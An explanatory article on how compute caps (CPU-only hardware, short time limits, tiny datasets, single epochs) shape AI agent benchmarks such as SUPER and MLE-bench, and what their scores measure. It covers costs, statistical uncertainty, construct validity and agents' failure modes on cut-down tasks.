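# Compute-limited evaluation of AI agents: CPU-only tasks, short training budgets and what the scores measure

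## What is limited in an agent evaluation, and why

Compute-limited evaluation tests AI agents on tasks that may use only a small, fixed amount of computing power. It is common in benchmarks (sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for machine-learning research, where the tasks consist largely of training and testing models, which can occupy expensive hardware for days. To keep the evaluation affordable, its designers may remove the graphics processor, stop every run after half an hour, or tell the agent to train a small model on ten examples. These restrictions can also change what the score measures, and it is often hard to tell from the outside whether they have.

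### Agents, tasks and training runs

An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a command line. The model reads the task, writes a command, receives the output and writes the next command, sometimes for hours. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the program around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together.

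An agent's score can depend heavily on its harness. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in three harnesses on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. GPT-4o earned a medal in 8.7% of the competitions with the AIDE harness, and in 4.4% and 0.8% with the other two. Part of the reason may be how much of the allowed time each harness used. AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its entry for up to 24 hours, while the other two tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, so the time limit had little effect on them.

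In a Kaggle task, the agent gets a dataset, a description and a metric, and submits predictions for examples whose answers it has not seen. Other benchmarks test other parts of a researcher's work. *SUPER* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, tests whether agents can set up and run little-known research code. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether they can reproduce the results of published papers from the original code and data. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents must replicate papers from scratch, without the original code. In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), they get datasets and existing methods and must develop a new method that beats the existing ones.

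Most of these tasks involve a training run, in which a program shows a model many examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. A CPU is the general-purpose processor found in every computer. A GPU is a chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic of neural networks. Roughly, then:

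training time ≈ (epochs × examples × calculations per example) ÷ (calculations per second)

Training time is the total number of calculations divided by the number the processor can do per second. The total grows with the size of the model, the number of examples and the number of epochs. Most ways of reducing the resources a task needs change one or more of these quantities. Removing the GPU reduces the calculations per second, often by a large factor, so the designer usually has to reduce the total too, with a smaller model, fewer examples or a single epoch.

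### Three budgets

An agent evaluation uses three resources, and readers can easily mistake a limit on one for a limit on another. Task compute is the processor, graphics card, memory and running time that the agent's code uses. Inference compute is what the language model uses to reason and write. Papers usually report it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and produces, or in dollars paid to the company that serves the model. Wall-clock time is the real time from start to finish, including both the time the code takes to run and the time the model takes to respond.

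Running out of task compute, money for model calls or time can end a run. On MLE-bench, agents had a machine with 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory and a GPU, but Chan and colleagues saw some issue commands that overloaded the memory or the disk, so the system killed the process and the run ended early. On CORE-Bench, the money for model calls ran out first. Siegel and colleagues stopped an agent once it had spent $4 on a task, and on the hardest tasks agents often reached that limit while still installing software, sometimes the same library repeatedly. On ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave an agent a description of the method it was supposed to find, but it had finished only 5 of 10 sub-tasks when its time ran out.

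However, a limit can end a run without deciding the score. When Siegel and colleagues raised their cost limit from $4 to $10 on their development tasks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 26% to 31%, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's did not change. GPT-4o's successes had cost $0.54 on average and its failures $2.59, so the limit was mostly cutting off runs that were already stuck.

Time limits also differ in what they count. The 30-minute limit in *SUPER* covers only the time in which commands execute, not the wait for the model's replies, and the model has a separate limit of 400,000 or 600,000 tokens. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026), a set of seven small training tasks, uses a watchdog program that kills the whole run after 40 to 120 minutes. The time the model spends composing an answer therefore counts, and nothing trains during it unless the agent has left a job running in the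 background. A slow connection to the model could leave an agent time for fewer experiments in *1GC-7RC*, but not in *SUPER*.

Reporting each resource separately makes differences in resource use visible. *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that build interactive simulations from video, lists about $9,700 in model fees, 1,044 hours of agent time and 286 GPU-hours of grading for nine methods on 222 tasks. Kimi K3 took the longest, averaging 82 minutes per task, but had no corresponding advantage in score.

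### The caps in seven benchmarks

A compute cap is any limit on task compute, either on the hardware or on how long it may run. Caps in this field range from half an hour on an ordinary CPU to a day or more on data-centre GPUs (the T4, A10, A100 and H100 are Nvidia models, listed from least to most powerful).

| Benchmark | Hardware | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|
| *SUPER* | CPU only | 30 minutes of command execution |
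| CORE-Bench, Siegel and colleagues | Small cloud machine; one with a T4 GPU where the task needs it | 2 hours |
| MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues | 36 virtual CPUs, 440 GB of memory, one A10 GPU | 24 hours |
| PaperBench, Starace and colleagues | One A10 GPU | 12 hours |
| RE-Bench, Wijk and colleagues | Up to 640 GB of GPU memory | 8 hours, or 8 to 32 |
| ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues | One A100 GPU | 12 or 24 hours |
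| 1GC-7RC, Kampa and colleagues | One A100 GPU | 40 to 120 minutes |

The PaperBench and RE-Bench rows need caution. PaperBench's rules set no limit on resources. Starace and colleagues chose 12 hours for practical reasons and ask later users to report what they allowed. For RE-Bench, a 2024 set of seven open-ended research-engineering tasks, the figures are second-hand and inconsistent. Kampa and colleagues list 8 hours, while Garikaparthi and colleagues list 8 to 32 hours and 640 GB of GPU memory, the equivalent of eight 80 GB cards. The memory figure is best read as an upper bound.

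### What a run costs

MLE-bench shows why designers worry about how much compute an evaluation uses. Each of its 75 competitions allows 24 hours on a GPU, so one pass takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours. The standard procedure uses three random seeds, which raises the total to as many as 5,400 GPU-hours. Chan and colleagues used 36 seeds for their main GPT-4o result, or up to 64,800 GPU-hours.

The dollar cost depends on the GPU. *InferenceBench* (2026), in which agents try to make language models run faster, prices an H100 at $1.99 per hour. At that rate, one pass over MLE-bench would cost about $3,600 and three passes about $10,700. MLE-bench specifies an A10, a smaller GPU that normally rents for less, so the actual cost should be lower, but it is still a large sum for a university group. A task in *SUPER* uses 2 to 3 cents of computing, and all 45 of its full-length tasks together cost about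 a dollar.

In many benchmarks, the language model now costs more than the machine it works on. Starace and colleagues estimate that one 12-hour attempt at one paper with OpenAI's o1 costs $400 in model fees, or $8,000 for all 20 papers, plus $66 per paper for an automated grader. Those 20 attempts take 240 hours of GPU time, which would cost under $500 even at the H100 price. In *InferenceBench*, twelve two-hour runs use $47.76 of GPU time, while evaluating a new agent costs roughly $70 to $1,650 in total, depending on the model. The GPU's share of the total falls from about two-thirds with the cheapest model to 3% with the most expensive.

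Agent benchmarks are expensive even when they don't test research. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks from a public leaderboard at about $800 in model fees, and the cost of all 242 runs it analyses at about $46,000. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites a cost of more than $2,200 for one pass of the most expensive model over SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software-repair tasks, and notes that developing an agent may take dozens of passes.

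A cap on task compute directly saves less money than one might expect. *SUPER* reports that its computing costs are negligible compared with the model fees. The indirect saving can be larger, because an agent that has to stop sooner also writes fewer tokens. The best agent tested by Chan and colleagues, which its harness kept prompting for up to 24 hours per competition, read 127.5 million tokens and wrote 15 million in a single pass.

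### Reasons beyond the bill

Access to hardware is a separate problem from cost, since a laboratory may be able to pay for a few hundred GPU-hours but be unable to get eight linked GPUs at once. Garikaparthi and colleagues argue that benchmarks requiring such machines are hard for others to reproduce. They included only papers whose experiments run on a CPU or within 24 GB of GPU memory, and report that the resulting tasks need 12 GB or less, though their own runs used an 80 GB card. Chan and colleagues recommend that anyone who cannot afford to run all of MLE-bench use its 22 easiest competitions, which still take 528 GPU-hours per pass.

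Short tasks on ordinary machines are also easy to run in parallel. CORE-Bench has 270 tasks with a limit of two hours each, so a single machine could need 540 hours. Siegel and colleagues spread the tasks over hundreds of virtual machines and finished in a little over two hours. Running tasks in parallel doesn't reduce the total machine time, and the evaluation still takes at least as long as its longest task. For MLE-bench the minimum is a day, which requires 75 GPUs.

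Quick, cheap passes matter because an evaluation needs more than one. Anthropic advises running several trials of each task because a model's output varies between attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) examined 60,000 recorded runs of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and found that single-pass scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass. An advertised improvement of two or three points may therefore be due to chance.

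Averaging over more passes reduces that luck only slowly, because the standard error of an average equals the spread of the single results divided by the square root of their number. Chan and colleagues give a standard error of 0.5 points for GPT-4o over 36 passes, which implies that single passes varied by about 0.5 × √36 = 3 points. Getting the error down to one point would take nine passes, or 16,200 GPU-hours for one agent. The seven time limits in 1GC-7RC add up to only seven hours, so Kampa and colleagues needed at most 245 GPU-hours to run seven agents five times each on every task, less than a seventh of what one pass over MLE-bench takes.

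Repetition averages out luck. It does nothing about a distortion that the cap itself introduces, since that is present in every run.

Designers also want other groups to be able to reproduce a score. *SUPER* includes only reference solutions that gave the same answer, to within 0.01, on every re-run, which is far easier to check when a run lasts minutes. A time limit alone does not make scores reproducible, because a faster GPU does more in an hour. When Starace and colleagues recruited people to attempt PaperBench for comparison, they could not always get A10 GPUs, so four attempts used the faster A100. They note that this may have let those people work somewhat faster.

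The newest reason for limiting compute comes from training agents rather than testing them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) describes running the agent's code inside that loop, with 128 attempts in each batch. If every attempt trained a model for ten minutes, one batch would use 21 hours of machine time, and learning takes many batches. In the experiments, improving a small model with 3 billion parameters at one task took one to three days on eight A100s, or 192 to 576 GPU-hours.

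*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) attributes most of the delay to dataset size, so it generates artificial tasks with only 50 to 200 examples. Each step then runs more than 13 times faster. After practicing on these tasks, models won medals on a light version of MLE-bench 20% to 67% more often than models that had only learned from worked examples. This is decent evidence that skill from tiny tasks carries over to real Kaggle competitions, but weaker evidence that tiny tasks would rank finished agents correctly.

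### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe traits such as personality directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models. A benchmark has high construct validity if its scores are good evidence for claims about the ability in question. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 benchmarks. Only 53% of the articles presenting these benchmarks offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

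A compute cap can make an evaluation less valid by removing part of the job being tested or by adding work the test isn't meant to measure. An agent told to train for one epoch never has to decide how long to train, though that decision is part of a researcher's job. Bean and colleagues warn that side skills a task happens to require will confound the score, and recommend measuring those skills separately. *SUPER* states that its restrictions do not make the tasks easier and often add work, such as making code written for a GPU run on a CPU. That work is a fair part of testing whether an agent can get unfamiliar research code running, but it is closer to a nuisance when testing whether an agent can do machine-learning research, because a researcher with a GPU would never face it.

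A cap that changes a benchmark's scores may also change what the benchmark measures. One way to check is to run the same agents under different caps and compare their rankings. If every agent loses a similar amount, the capped test may still be useful for comparing them. If the ranking flips, the two tests reward different things. Siegel and colleagues found such a flip when comparing inference budgets. With less than about $2.50 to spend per task, GPT-4o-mini reproduced more papers than GPT-4o, but with more to spend, GPT-4o came out ahead. The low limit favored the model that produced more results per dollar over the one that could do more once money was no longer the obstacle.

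## Small models, data samples and implementation instructions

*SUPER* has the tightest cap of the seven benchmarks in the table above, and it explains in detail how its tasks were made to fit. Each task adapts an experiment from published research code so that an ordinary CPU can finish it in ten minutes. Much of the reduction comes from lines in the task text, such as "run a single epoch", which *SUPER* calls implementation instructions. These lines save computing time, but they also remove decisions that a researcher would normally have to make.

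### Building a ten-minute task

The designers began with Papers With Code, a database that linked research papers to their code repositories. They sampled papers that used text data and had repositories from 2021 or later. They wanted code that few people had used, because popular projects tend to have better documentation. The median repository in the set had 14 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like, compared with 12,557 for SWE-bench. A few of the 45 repositories were well known, such as the search system ColBERT, which had 2,826 stars.

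For each repository, the designers wrote a task around one experiment mentioned in the documentation or run by a script. Where possible, they asked for a different dataset or model from the documented one, so that copying a command would not be enough. Each task specifies the repository, the experiment to run, the numbers to report and their format, and any implementation instructions.

They then shrank the experiment by choosing small models such as gpt2-small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2. They also added instructions such as "only load the first 10 examples of the dataset" or the one limiting training to a single epoch. If the original experiment made three passes over 20,000 examples, the formula for training time implies that one pass over ten examples takes 1/6,000 as many calculations, before any saving from the smaller model. Even on a CPU a hundred times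 slower than the original GPU, training would take 1/60 of the time. Installing the software may well then take longer than training the model.

Next, the designers hired programmers through the freelancing site Upwork to solve every task. Under the guidelines, the programmers were to use a CPU and aim for a notebook that ran from start to finish in less than five to seven minutes. (A notebook is a document made of cells, each holding code that can run separately.) If the notebook took longer, they were to look for settings to reduce, such as the number of epochs or the amount of data, and consult the designers. Some of the cuts may therefore have come from the person solving the task rather than the person who wrote it.

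The experts earned $30 to $40 an hour, normally for at most four hours per task. Fifty solutions cost $6,580, or about $132 each, which pays for three to four and a half hours of work. So a skilled person took about half a day to get a ten-minute experiment running from somebody else's code. This fits a finding by Storks and colleagues (2023), cited in *SUPER*, that both beginners and experienced researchers consider setting up the code the hardest part of reproducing an experiment. The designers kept 45 of the 50 solutions. The five they dropped included any that needed a different version of Python, which their test environment could not handle.

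Finally, the designers wrote the experts' decisions back into the tasks. Under the guidelines, experts were to keep default settings wherever possible and report any choice that somebody else might have made differently. The guidelines' example is batch size, the number of examples a program processes at once. If the code had no default and the expert picked 8, the expert had to report it, and the designers added it to the task.

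The experts' solutions average 44 lines of code spread over 14 cells. An agent usually has to write more than that, because it must write commands to read files that a person would open in an editor.

### One correct answer and a short run

The designers give two reasons for the implementation instructions: to make grading fair and to limit computing time. An agent's accuracy on a task is the share of its reported values that match the expert's to within 0.01. If the task left the batch size open, two agents could both do the task properly and get different numbers, and the grader would mark at least one of them wrong. An instruction to load ten examples both determines the answer and shortens the run.

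Under this kind of grading, an accuracy measured on ten examples is a reasonable check that the agent ran the intended code on the intended data with the intended settings. If the agent skips an instruction, by mistake or on purpose, the number usually changes and the agent loses the credit. With only ten examples, the accuracy is far too noisy to show whether the trained model is good.

*SUPER* also includes 604 automatically generated tasks. GPT-4o wrote them from the repositories' documentation and was instructed to pick the smallest model in any family. No expert solved these tasks, so there are no reference answers, and the grader only checks that the right script ran for at least ten seconds without an error. On sub-problems that did have reference answers, this check agreed with the accuracy score in 69% of cases. The tasks are meant for developing agents, and the check is good enough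 for that, but an agent can pass it while using the wrong settings.

A benchmark can also get a gradable answer by running the experiment at full size. *XStack* (2026), which tests whether agents can migrate machine-learning repositories, accepts experiments that take up to about ten hours on a machine with TPUs, Google's AI chips. It compares the result with a target based on a published value. For TD-MPC2, a program that learns to control simulated bodies, the trained model must average at least 750 points out of 1,000 at making a simulated walker run. A target range like this allows for small differences in settings that would prevent an exact match, and reaching it shows that the code trains a working model. A run can take up to sixty times as long as one in *SUPER*, and it uses much faster hardware.

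### Which decisions are left to the agent

A researcher who starts from somebody else's code has to decide which model to use, how much data to train on and how long to train. In *SUPER*, the designers or the experts have already made most of these decisions.

| Decision | Who makes it | What the agent still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Designer | Find where the code names the model and get the new one to load |
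| Amount of data | Designer or expert | Find where the code loads the data and cut it there |
| Length of training | Designer or expert | Find the setting for epochs and change it |
| Settings with no default, such as batch size | Expert | Find the setting and copy the value |
| What to measure | Designer | Produce the number in the required format |
| Software versions | Agent | Work out which versions run together |
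| Changes for running on a CPU | Agent | Find the lines that assume a GPU and rewrite them |

For the first four rows, the task tests whether the agent can find where a setting is defined more than whether it can choose a good value. The agent never has to judge whether ten examples are enough to learn anything from. Finding the setting can still be hard, because the number of epochs may be a command-line option, an entry in a configuration file or a constant deep inside a script, and a value in one place sometimes overrides a value in another.

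The last two rows involve real engineering decisions, as does loading a new dataset whose column names differ from those the code expects. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) describes the 45 full tasks as reproductions from scratch without hints. That is a fair description of the procedure only, because the instructions give values and the agent has to work out how to apply them. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), a survey of evaluation tools, classifies *SUPER* as a test of whether agents can deploy a repository's code "when given instructions". A high score would be weak evidence that an agent can plan an experiment.

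In newer tasks from the same institute, the prompt also scales down the experiment but leaves more for the agent to decide. One example is in *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eleven benchmarks for scientific work. The agent has to test an idea for recognizing emotions in conversations. The prompt limits the first experiment to 20 conversations and suggests a single value for each of two settings. The agent must write the code, analyze the results and produce a report, which a language model grades against a list of criteria.

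In the other task, about ways of prompting language models, the agent must write a program that can run the experiment at three sizes. The smallest uses 10 training questions and 5 evaluation questions, the middle one 100 and 50, and the largest the full dataset. The agent starts with the smallest, moves to the middle one if that works, and must wait for a person to check the results before running the largest. The small run is a trial for the larger ones, as is normal in research, whereas in *SUPER* it is the whole experiment. The agent has to judge whether the trial went well enough to continue.

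### Scores in 2024 and 2025

When *SUPER* appeared in 2024, the best agent was GPT-4o in SWE-agent, a harness built for fixing software bugs. It scored 16.3% on the 45 full tasks and 46.1% on 152 smaller sub-problems taken from them. Llama 3.1 70B, the better of the two open models tested, scored at most 6.1% on the full tasks.

A year later, Bragg and colleagues ran the full tasks with newer models, using ReAct, a simple harness in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. GPT-5 scored 41.1%, the smaller GPT-5-mini 34.6%, Claude Sonnet 4 22.6% and OpenAI's o3 16.3%. These figures are imprecise because there were only 45 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from about 28% to 54%, so its lead over GPT-5-mini, which cost less than a fifth as much per task, may be due to chance. GPT-4o scored 5.9%, compared with 12.2% in a ReAct harness in 2024, but the confidence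 interval for the newer score includes the older one.

The harness mattered at least as much as the model. GPT-5's score fell from 41.1% to 3.6% when Bragg and colleagues moved it from ReAct to Smolagents Coder, another general-purpose harness. A low score on this benchmark therefore can't by itself show that the model lacks the skill. Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for ReAct-style work, which would make it less adaptable to other harnesses.

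These results are old, and current models would very likely do much better. CORE-Bench is a similar benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce papers from their own code. Bragg and colleagues recorded a best score of 56.8% on its hardest version. The maintainers of the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard have since declared it solved. They did so after Claude Opus 4.5, in a harness based on Claude Code, far outscored their own harness and they had corrected a few grading errors by hand. Scores on other parts of AstaBench have risen less. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (Borthwick, 2026) reports that the top score on DS-1000, a set of short data-science coding problems, rose from 78.0% to 87.3% by 20 November 2026.

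### Where the 2024 agents failed

GPT-4o's failures show which parts of a cut-down task cause trouble. *SUPER* creates a sub-problem by taking an expert's notebook and removing the cells that dealt with one difficulty. The environment runs the other cells that come before the goal, and the agent has to solve that difficulty itself. In a sub-problem about processors, for example, the agent is told that some steps have already run and that it must now get the training script to work on a CPU.

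| Type of sub-problem | Number | Average lines in the expert's solution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running on a CPU | 11 | 5.1 | 73% |
| Runtime issues, such as mismatched data shapes | 14 | 5.8 | 61% |
| Dependencies (the other software the code needs) | 30 | 4.1 | 54% |
| Goal (running the final script and reporting the result) | 38 | 6.5 | 43% |
| Configuration | 19 | 8.2 | 38% |
| Data | 36 | 22.7 | 27% |
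| Other | 4 | 3.8 | not given |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages, which correspond to whole numbers out of 152. The accuracies appear to be those of SWE-agent with GPT-4o, because their average, weighted by the counts, matches that agent's overall accuracy of 46.1% if it also solved the four sub-problems under "other".

The designers conclude that agents did better when they had a specific error message to fix than when the problem was open-ended. Porting code to a CPU fits that explanation. Code that requires a GPU normally stops at once on a machine without one, with an error message about the missing device, and the fix is often to delete a few commands that send data to the GPU.

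If an agent fails to carry out an instruction to load only ten examples, the program still runs, but it trains on the whole dataset, takes longer and produces a number that doesn't match the expected one. To follow the instruction, the agent has to read the code and find where the data is loaded, and the designers found that agents commonly skipped this step. One agent, for example, added the option `n_examples=10` to a command although the program had no such option. Agents also overlooked an option that did exist and tried unsuccessfully to edit the files instead. Once they had settled on an approach, they didn't reconsider it until it failed.

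The 73% for running on a CPU is 8 out of 11 sub-problems, so it is much less certain than it looks. Two more failures would have lowered it to 55%, about the same as for dependencies. The standard 95% interval is roughly 43% to 90%, compared with 15% to 43% for the 36 data sub-problems. It is reasonable to believe that GPT-4o was better at CPU porting than at data work, but not that it was better at CPU porting than at fixing dependencies. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, since several sub-problems can come from the same repository. Each sub-problem also points the agent to the difficulty, whereas in a full task the agent has to notice it first.

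The 27% for data is also hard to interpret because the category combines downloading an unfamiliar dataset, rewriting the code that reads it and cutting it to ten examples. The expert solutions average almost 23 lines, while taking the first ten items of a list usually requires one. Most of the difficulty probably comes from the unfamiliar dataset, which the designers added to make the tasks harder, not to save compute. The invented `n_examples` option shows that cutting the dataset causes some failures, but not how many.

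The restrictions should account for between 7% and 43% of the sub-problems. The lower figure counts only running on a CPU, the one category that exists entirely because of the cap. The upper figure, 66 out of 152, adds every configuration and data sub-problem, as if all of them came from the cuts.

*SUPER* scores agents on their answers and also on landmarks, which are lines of output that a correct run should produce, such as a message that training has finished. On the sub-problems, SWE-agent with GPT-4o reached 74.9% of the landmarks and 46.1% accuracy. An agent that trains with the wrong settings can reach the landmark and still report the wrong number, so missed instructions could explain part of this gap. Some of the gap reflects agents that got partway and stopped.

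### Do the restrictions make the tasks easier?

The designers argue plausibly that their restrictions often add work. Besides porting GPU code, the agent has to find the data loader and edit files, and how well it edits them depends on the tools in its harness. When the designers gave their ReAct agent a dedicated command for editing files, its accuracy on the sub-problems rose from 37.0% to 41.6%.

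It is harder to tell how much the extra work lowered the headline score, but we can make a rough estimate for CPU porting. If the 11 sub-problems came from different tasks, and an agent that fails at this step fails the task, then a 73% success rate means that removing the step would multiply the score on those tasks by 1/0.73, raising it from about 16% to 22%. Those tasks are about a quarter of the 45, so the overall score would rise by around 1.5 percentage points. This effect is small and should be even smaller for current models.

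*SUPER* also claims that the restrictions "do not make the task any easier for the agent". This is more doubtful, because a shorter run gives faster feedback. Some mistakes only show up after training, such as when the evaluation script can't find a file that the training script should have saved. In a full-size experiment, the agent may wait hours to find this out. In *SUPER* it waits minutes, and the 30-minute limit allows four to six complete runs if each takes five to seven minutes. A short training run also tends to print less, which helps because the agent has a fixed token allowance and single commands have produced 10,000 to 40,000 tokens of output.

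A run that takes longer than expected also gives the agent reason to suspect that it missed one of the reductions in scale. In a full-size experiment, a run of several hours might be normal. Any command still running after five minutes returns control to the agent, which can then stop it or keep waiting. The designers' prompt lists an incorrect number of epochs as one reason to stop.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o didn't benefit much from extra attempts. The designers tested a version of their agent that reviewed its failure and tried again, up to three times, whenever it ended without submitting an answer. Accuracy on the sub-problems rose only from 41.6% to 45.4%. However, each attempt got a third of the tokens, and an agent that submitted a wrong answer could not try again. Stronger models may also make better use of a quick error message than GPT-4o did.

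Instructions may also help by leaving agents fewer choices to make. *SUPER* has no version in which agents choose the settings themselves, but *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on 60 research tasks in 11 scientific fields, varying the amount of guidance while keeping the problem, data and scoring the same. In one task, about a physical system that changes over time, the fullest version supplied the equations and the procedure for solving them. The next described only the kind of equation and suitable methods, and the one after that gave only the data and the goal.

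Averaged over 18 combinations of model and harness, agents scored 26.6 with neither the method nor the procedure, 29.1 with only the method and 50.9 with the full step-by-step procedure. The instructions in *SUPER* are closer to naming the method, because they fix a value and leave the steps to the agent. If the result carries over, making these choices for the agent helps it only a little. This evidence is suggestive at best, because choosing a method for a physics problem is quite different from choosing a number of epochs.

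Guidance can also hide differences between agents. With the full procedure, Claude Opus 5 scored 72.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at its "ultra" reasoning setting, scored 71.8. When both had to find the method themselves, Claude Opus 5 dropped to 40.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol to 51.6. The two ran in different harnesses, and Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 only once, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is about three times the typical variation between GPT-5.6 Sol's runs. The guided version alone would have shown almost no difference between the two agents. Detailed instructions could have the same effect in a compute-limited benchmark, even if they left the average score unchanged.

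### The missing comparison

*SUPER* did not test agents on the same tasks without the restrictions, so their net effect on difficulty is unknown. Zhou and colleagues varied the guidance but not the computing. Measuring the effect of the restrictions would require giving the same agents the same experiments at different sizes.

Three versions of each task would be enough to separate the effect of the extra editing from that of faster feedback. In a full-size version, the agent would run the original experiment on a GPU. The cut-down version would be the present task, in which the agent has to shrink the experiment itself. In a pre-cut version, the code would already load ten examples, train for one epoch and run on a CPU, and the agent would do everything else. The difference between the cut-down and pre-cut scores would measure how much the extra editing lowers scores. The difference between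 the pre-cut and full-size scores would mostly reflect the benefit of a short run. Comparing the cut-down and full-size scores would test the designers' claim directly.

The pre-cut version would be fairly easy to make, because the experts' notebooks already contain the necessary changes and the method for creating sub-problems can run chosen cells in advance. The full-size version would need new reference results. Exact matching might not work for long GPU runs, where small arithmetic differences can build up, so a target range like those in *XStack* would be safer. The smaller versions would then need comparably lenient grading, or the experiment would measure the strictness of the grading.

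Testing the effect of the choices themselves would require a fourth version that left out the settings and asked for the best result the agent could get in ten minutes. Deleting the instructions from the present tasks would not be enough, because an agent could then make sensible choices and still miss the expert's number, which would lower its score for reasons unrelated to its judgment.

Forty-five tasks would be too few to detect a modest effect in a single pass. Suppose an agent's result differed between two versions on a fifth of the tasks, in either direction. The standard error of the difference in scores would be about √(0.2 ÷ 45), or 6.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval would extend about 13 points either way. Repeating each task several times would reduce the uncertainty due to luck within a run, but narrowing the interval much further would take more repositories.

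Full-size experiments would cost more in expert labor than in computing. If every run took ten hours, one pass would need 450 GPU-hours, or about $900 at the H100 price used earlier, compared with about a dollar for the present tasks. At $132 per solution, 45 new reference solutions would cost about $5,900, even if the experts needed no more time to set up the full-size experiments than the present ones.

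## Running without a GPU

Removing the GPU is the easiest of *SUPER*'s restrictions to test on its own, because a designer can run the same tasks on the same machine with and without one. Chan and colleagues did this for MLE-bench in 2024 and found that GPT-4o won about as many medals without a GPU as with one. GPT-4o seems to have gained little from the GPU when it had one, so this result doesn't show that GPUs don't matter for these tasks.

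### What the agent has to do differently

Most deep-learning code reaches the GPU through CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on its graphics cards. On a machine without a GPU, the agent has to redirect these calls to the CPU. GPT-4o usually managed this in *SUPER*.

Code written for a GPU can also run slowly or fail on a CPU because of its number format. Such code often stores numbers in 16 bits rather than 32, which halves the memory they need and speeds up the arithmetic. Many CPUs have no fast circuits for 16-bit arithmetic, and older versions of PyTorch, the library behind most research code, don't support some 16-bit operations on a CPU. The agent then has to switch the model to 32 bits.

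Some libraries are designed mainly to run on a GPU, such as flash_attn, a fast implementation of attention, the operation that lets a language model relate the words in a text to each other. Without a GPU, the agent has to find a setting that selects a slower implementation, or write its own implementation. Sometimes neither is practical. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 44 recent machine-learning repositories for *ResearchEnvBench*, and 15 of them had no training or inference program that could run on a CPU. A CPU-only benchmark has to leave such repositories out, so dropping the GPU changes which tasks the benchmark can contain as well as how hard they are.

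Running without a GPU can raise the memory limit. The A10 GPU that MLE-bench uses has 24 GB of its own memory, while the machine around it has 440 GB. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 GB in 32-bit format, so it would not fit on the GPU but would fit easily in main memory, although it would run very slowly there.

Running time is usually the bigger problem, because it can rule out a method altogether. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of methods for making predictions from tables of data, limits each training run to an hour. About 16% of runs with two kinds of neural network, TabM and ModernNCA, hit that limit on a CPU, compared with less than 0.1% on a GPU. The designers expect that running these two on CPUs would make their predictions noticeably worse but have very little effect on a third, RealMLP. These networks are small by current standards, and an hour on a CPU may not be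 enough to train a large image or language model for a single epoch.

An agent without a GPU may do best with methods such as decision trees, which train quickly on a CPU and are often competitive on tabular data. Choosing them shows good judgment about the hardware, but gives no evidence about whether the agent can train a large neural network.

### GPT-4o with no GPU, one GPU and two

Chan and colleagues wanted to know whether hardware affected the scores and whether agents would adapt to the machine, for example by training smaller models when they had only CPUs. They ran GPT-4o in the AIDE harness on three versions of their standard machine. The ± values in the table are standard errors.

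| Hardware | Seeds | Competitions with a medal | Difference from one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs only | 3 | 9.1 ± 1.0% | +0.4 ± 1.1 points |
| One A10 GPU | 36 | 8.7 ± 0.5% | |
| Two A10 GPUs | 3 | 10.2 ± 2.0% | +1.5 ± 2.1 points |

The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For CPUs against one GPU, it is √(1.0² + 0.5²) = 1.1 points, which gives a 95% interval from −1.8 to +2.6. For two GPUs against one, the interval runs from −2.5 to +5.5. Both intervals include zero, so neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

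These intervals are probably too narrow, because three seeds give a poor estimate of how much the results vary. The 36 standard passes give a better estimate, a standard deviation of about 3 points for a single pass. If CPU-only passes vary as much, the average of three has a standard error of 3/√3 = 1.7 points, and the interval for the difference widens to between −3.1 and +3.9 points. The experiment is therefore compatible with GPT-4o losing about a third of its medals without a GPU.

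Even if the true difference is zero, that may reflect GPT-4o more than the competitions. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the runs with two GPUs and found no attempt to use the second one. They also report that agents rarely mentioned how long their code would take to run. An agent that doesn't plan around its hardware is unlikely to produce a better model just because it has a faster processor.

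Many runs also failed for reasons that may have had little to do with hardware. With the standard machine, only 54.9% of GPT-4o's attempts produced a valid submission. According to the public leaderboard, reproduced in *ScienceFlow* (2026), a paper on a newer agent, GPT-4o won medals in 18.6% of the 22 low-complexity competitions and 3.1% of the 38 medium ones. The low-complexity group therefore accounted for about four of its six or seven medals per pass. Methods that need little compute may have been enough to win these, although the complexity labels measure how long an engineer would need to work, not how long the models take to train.

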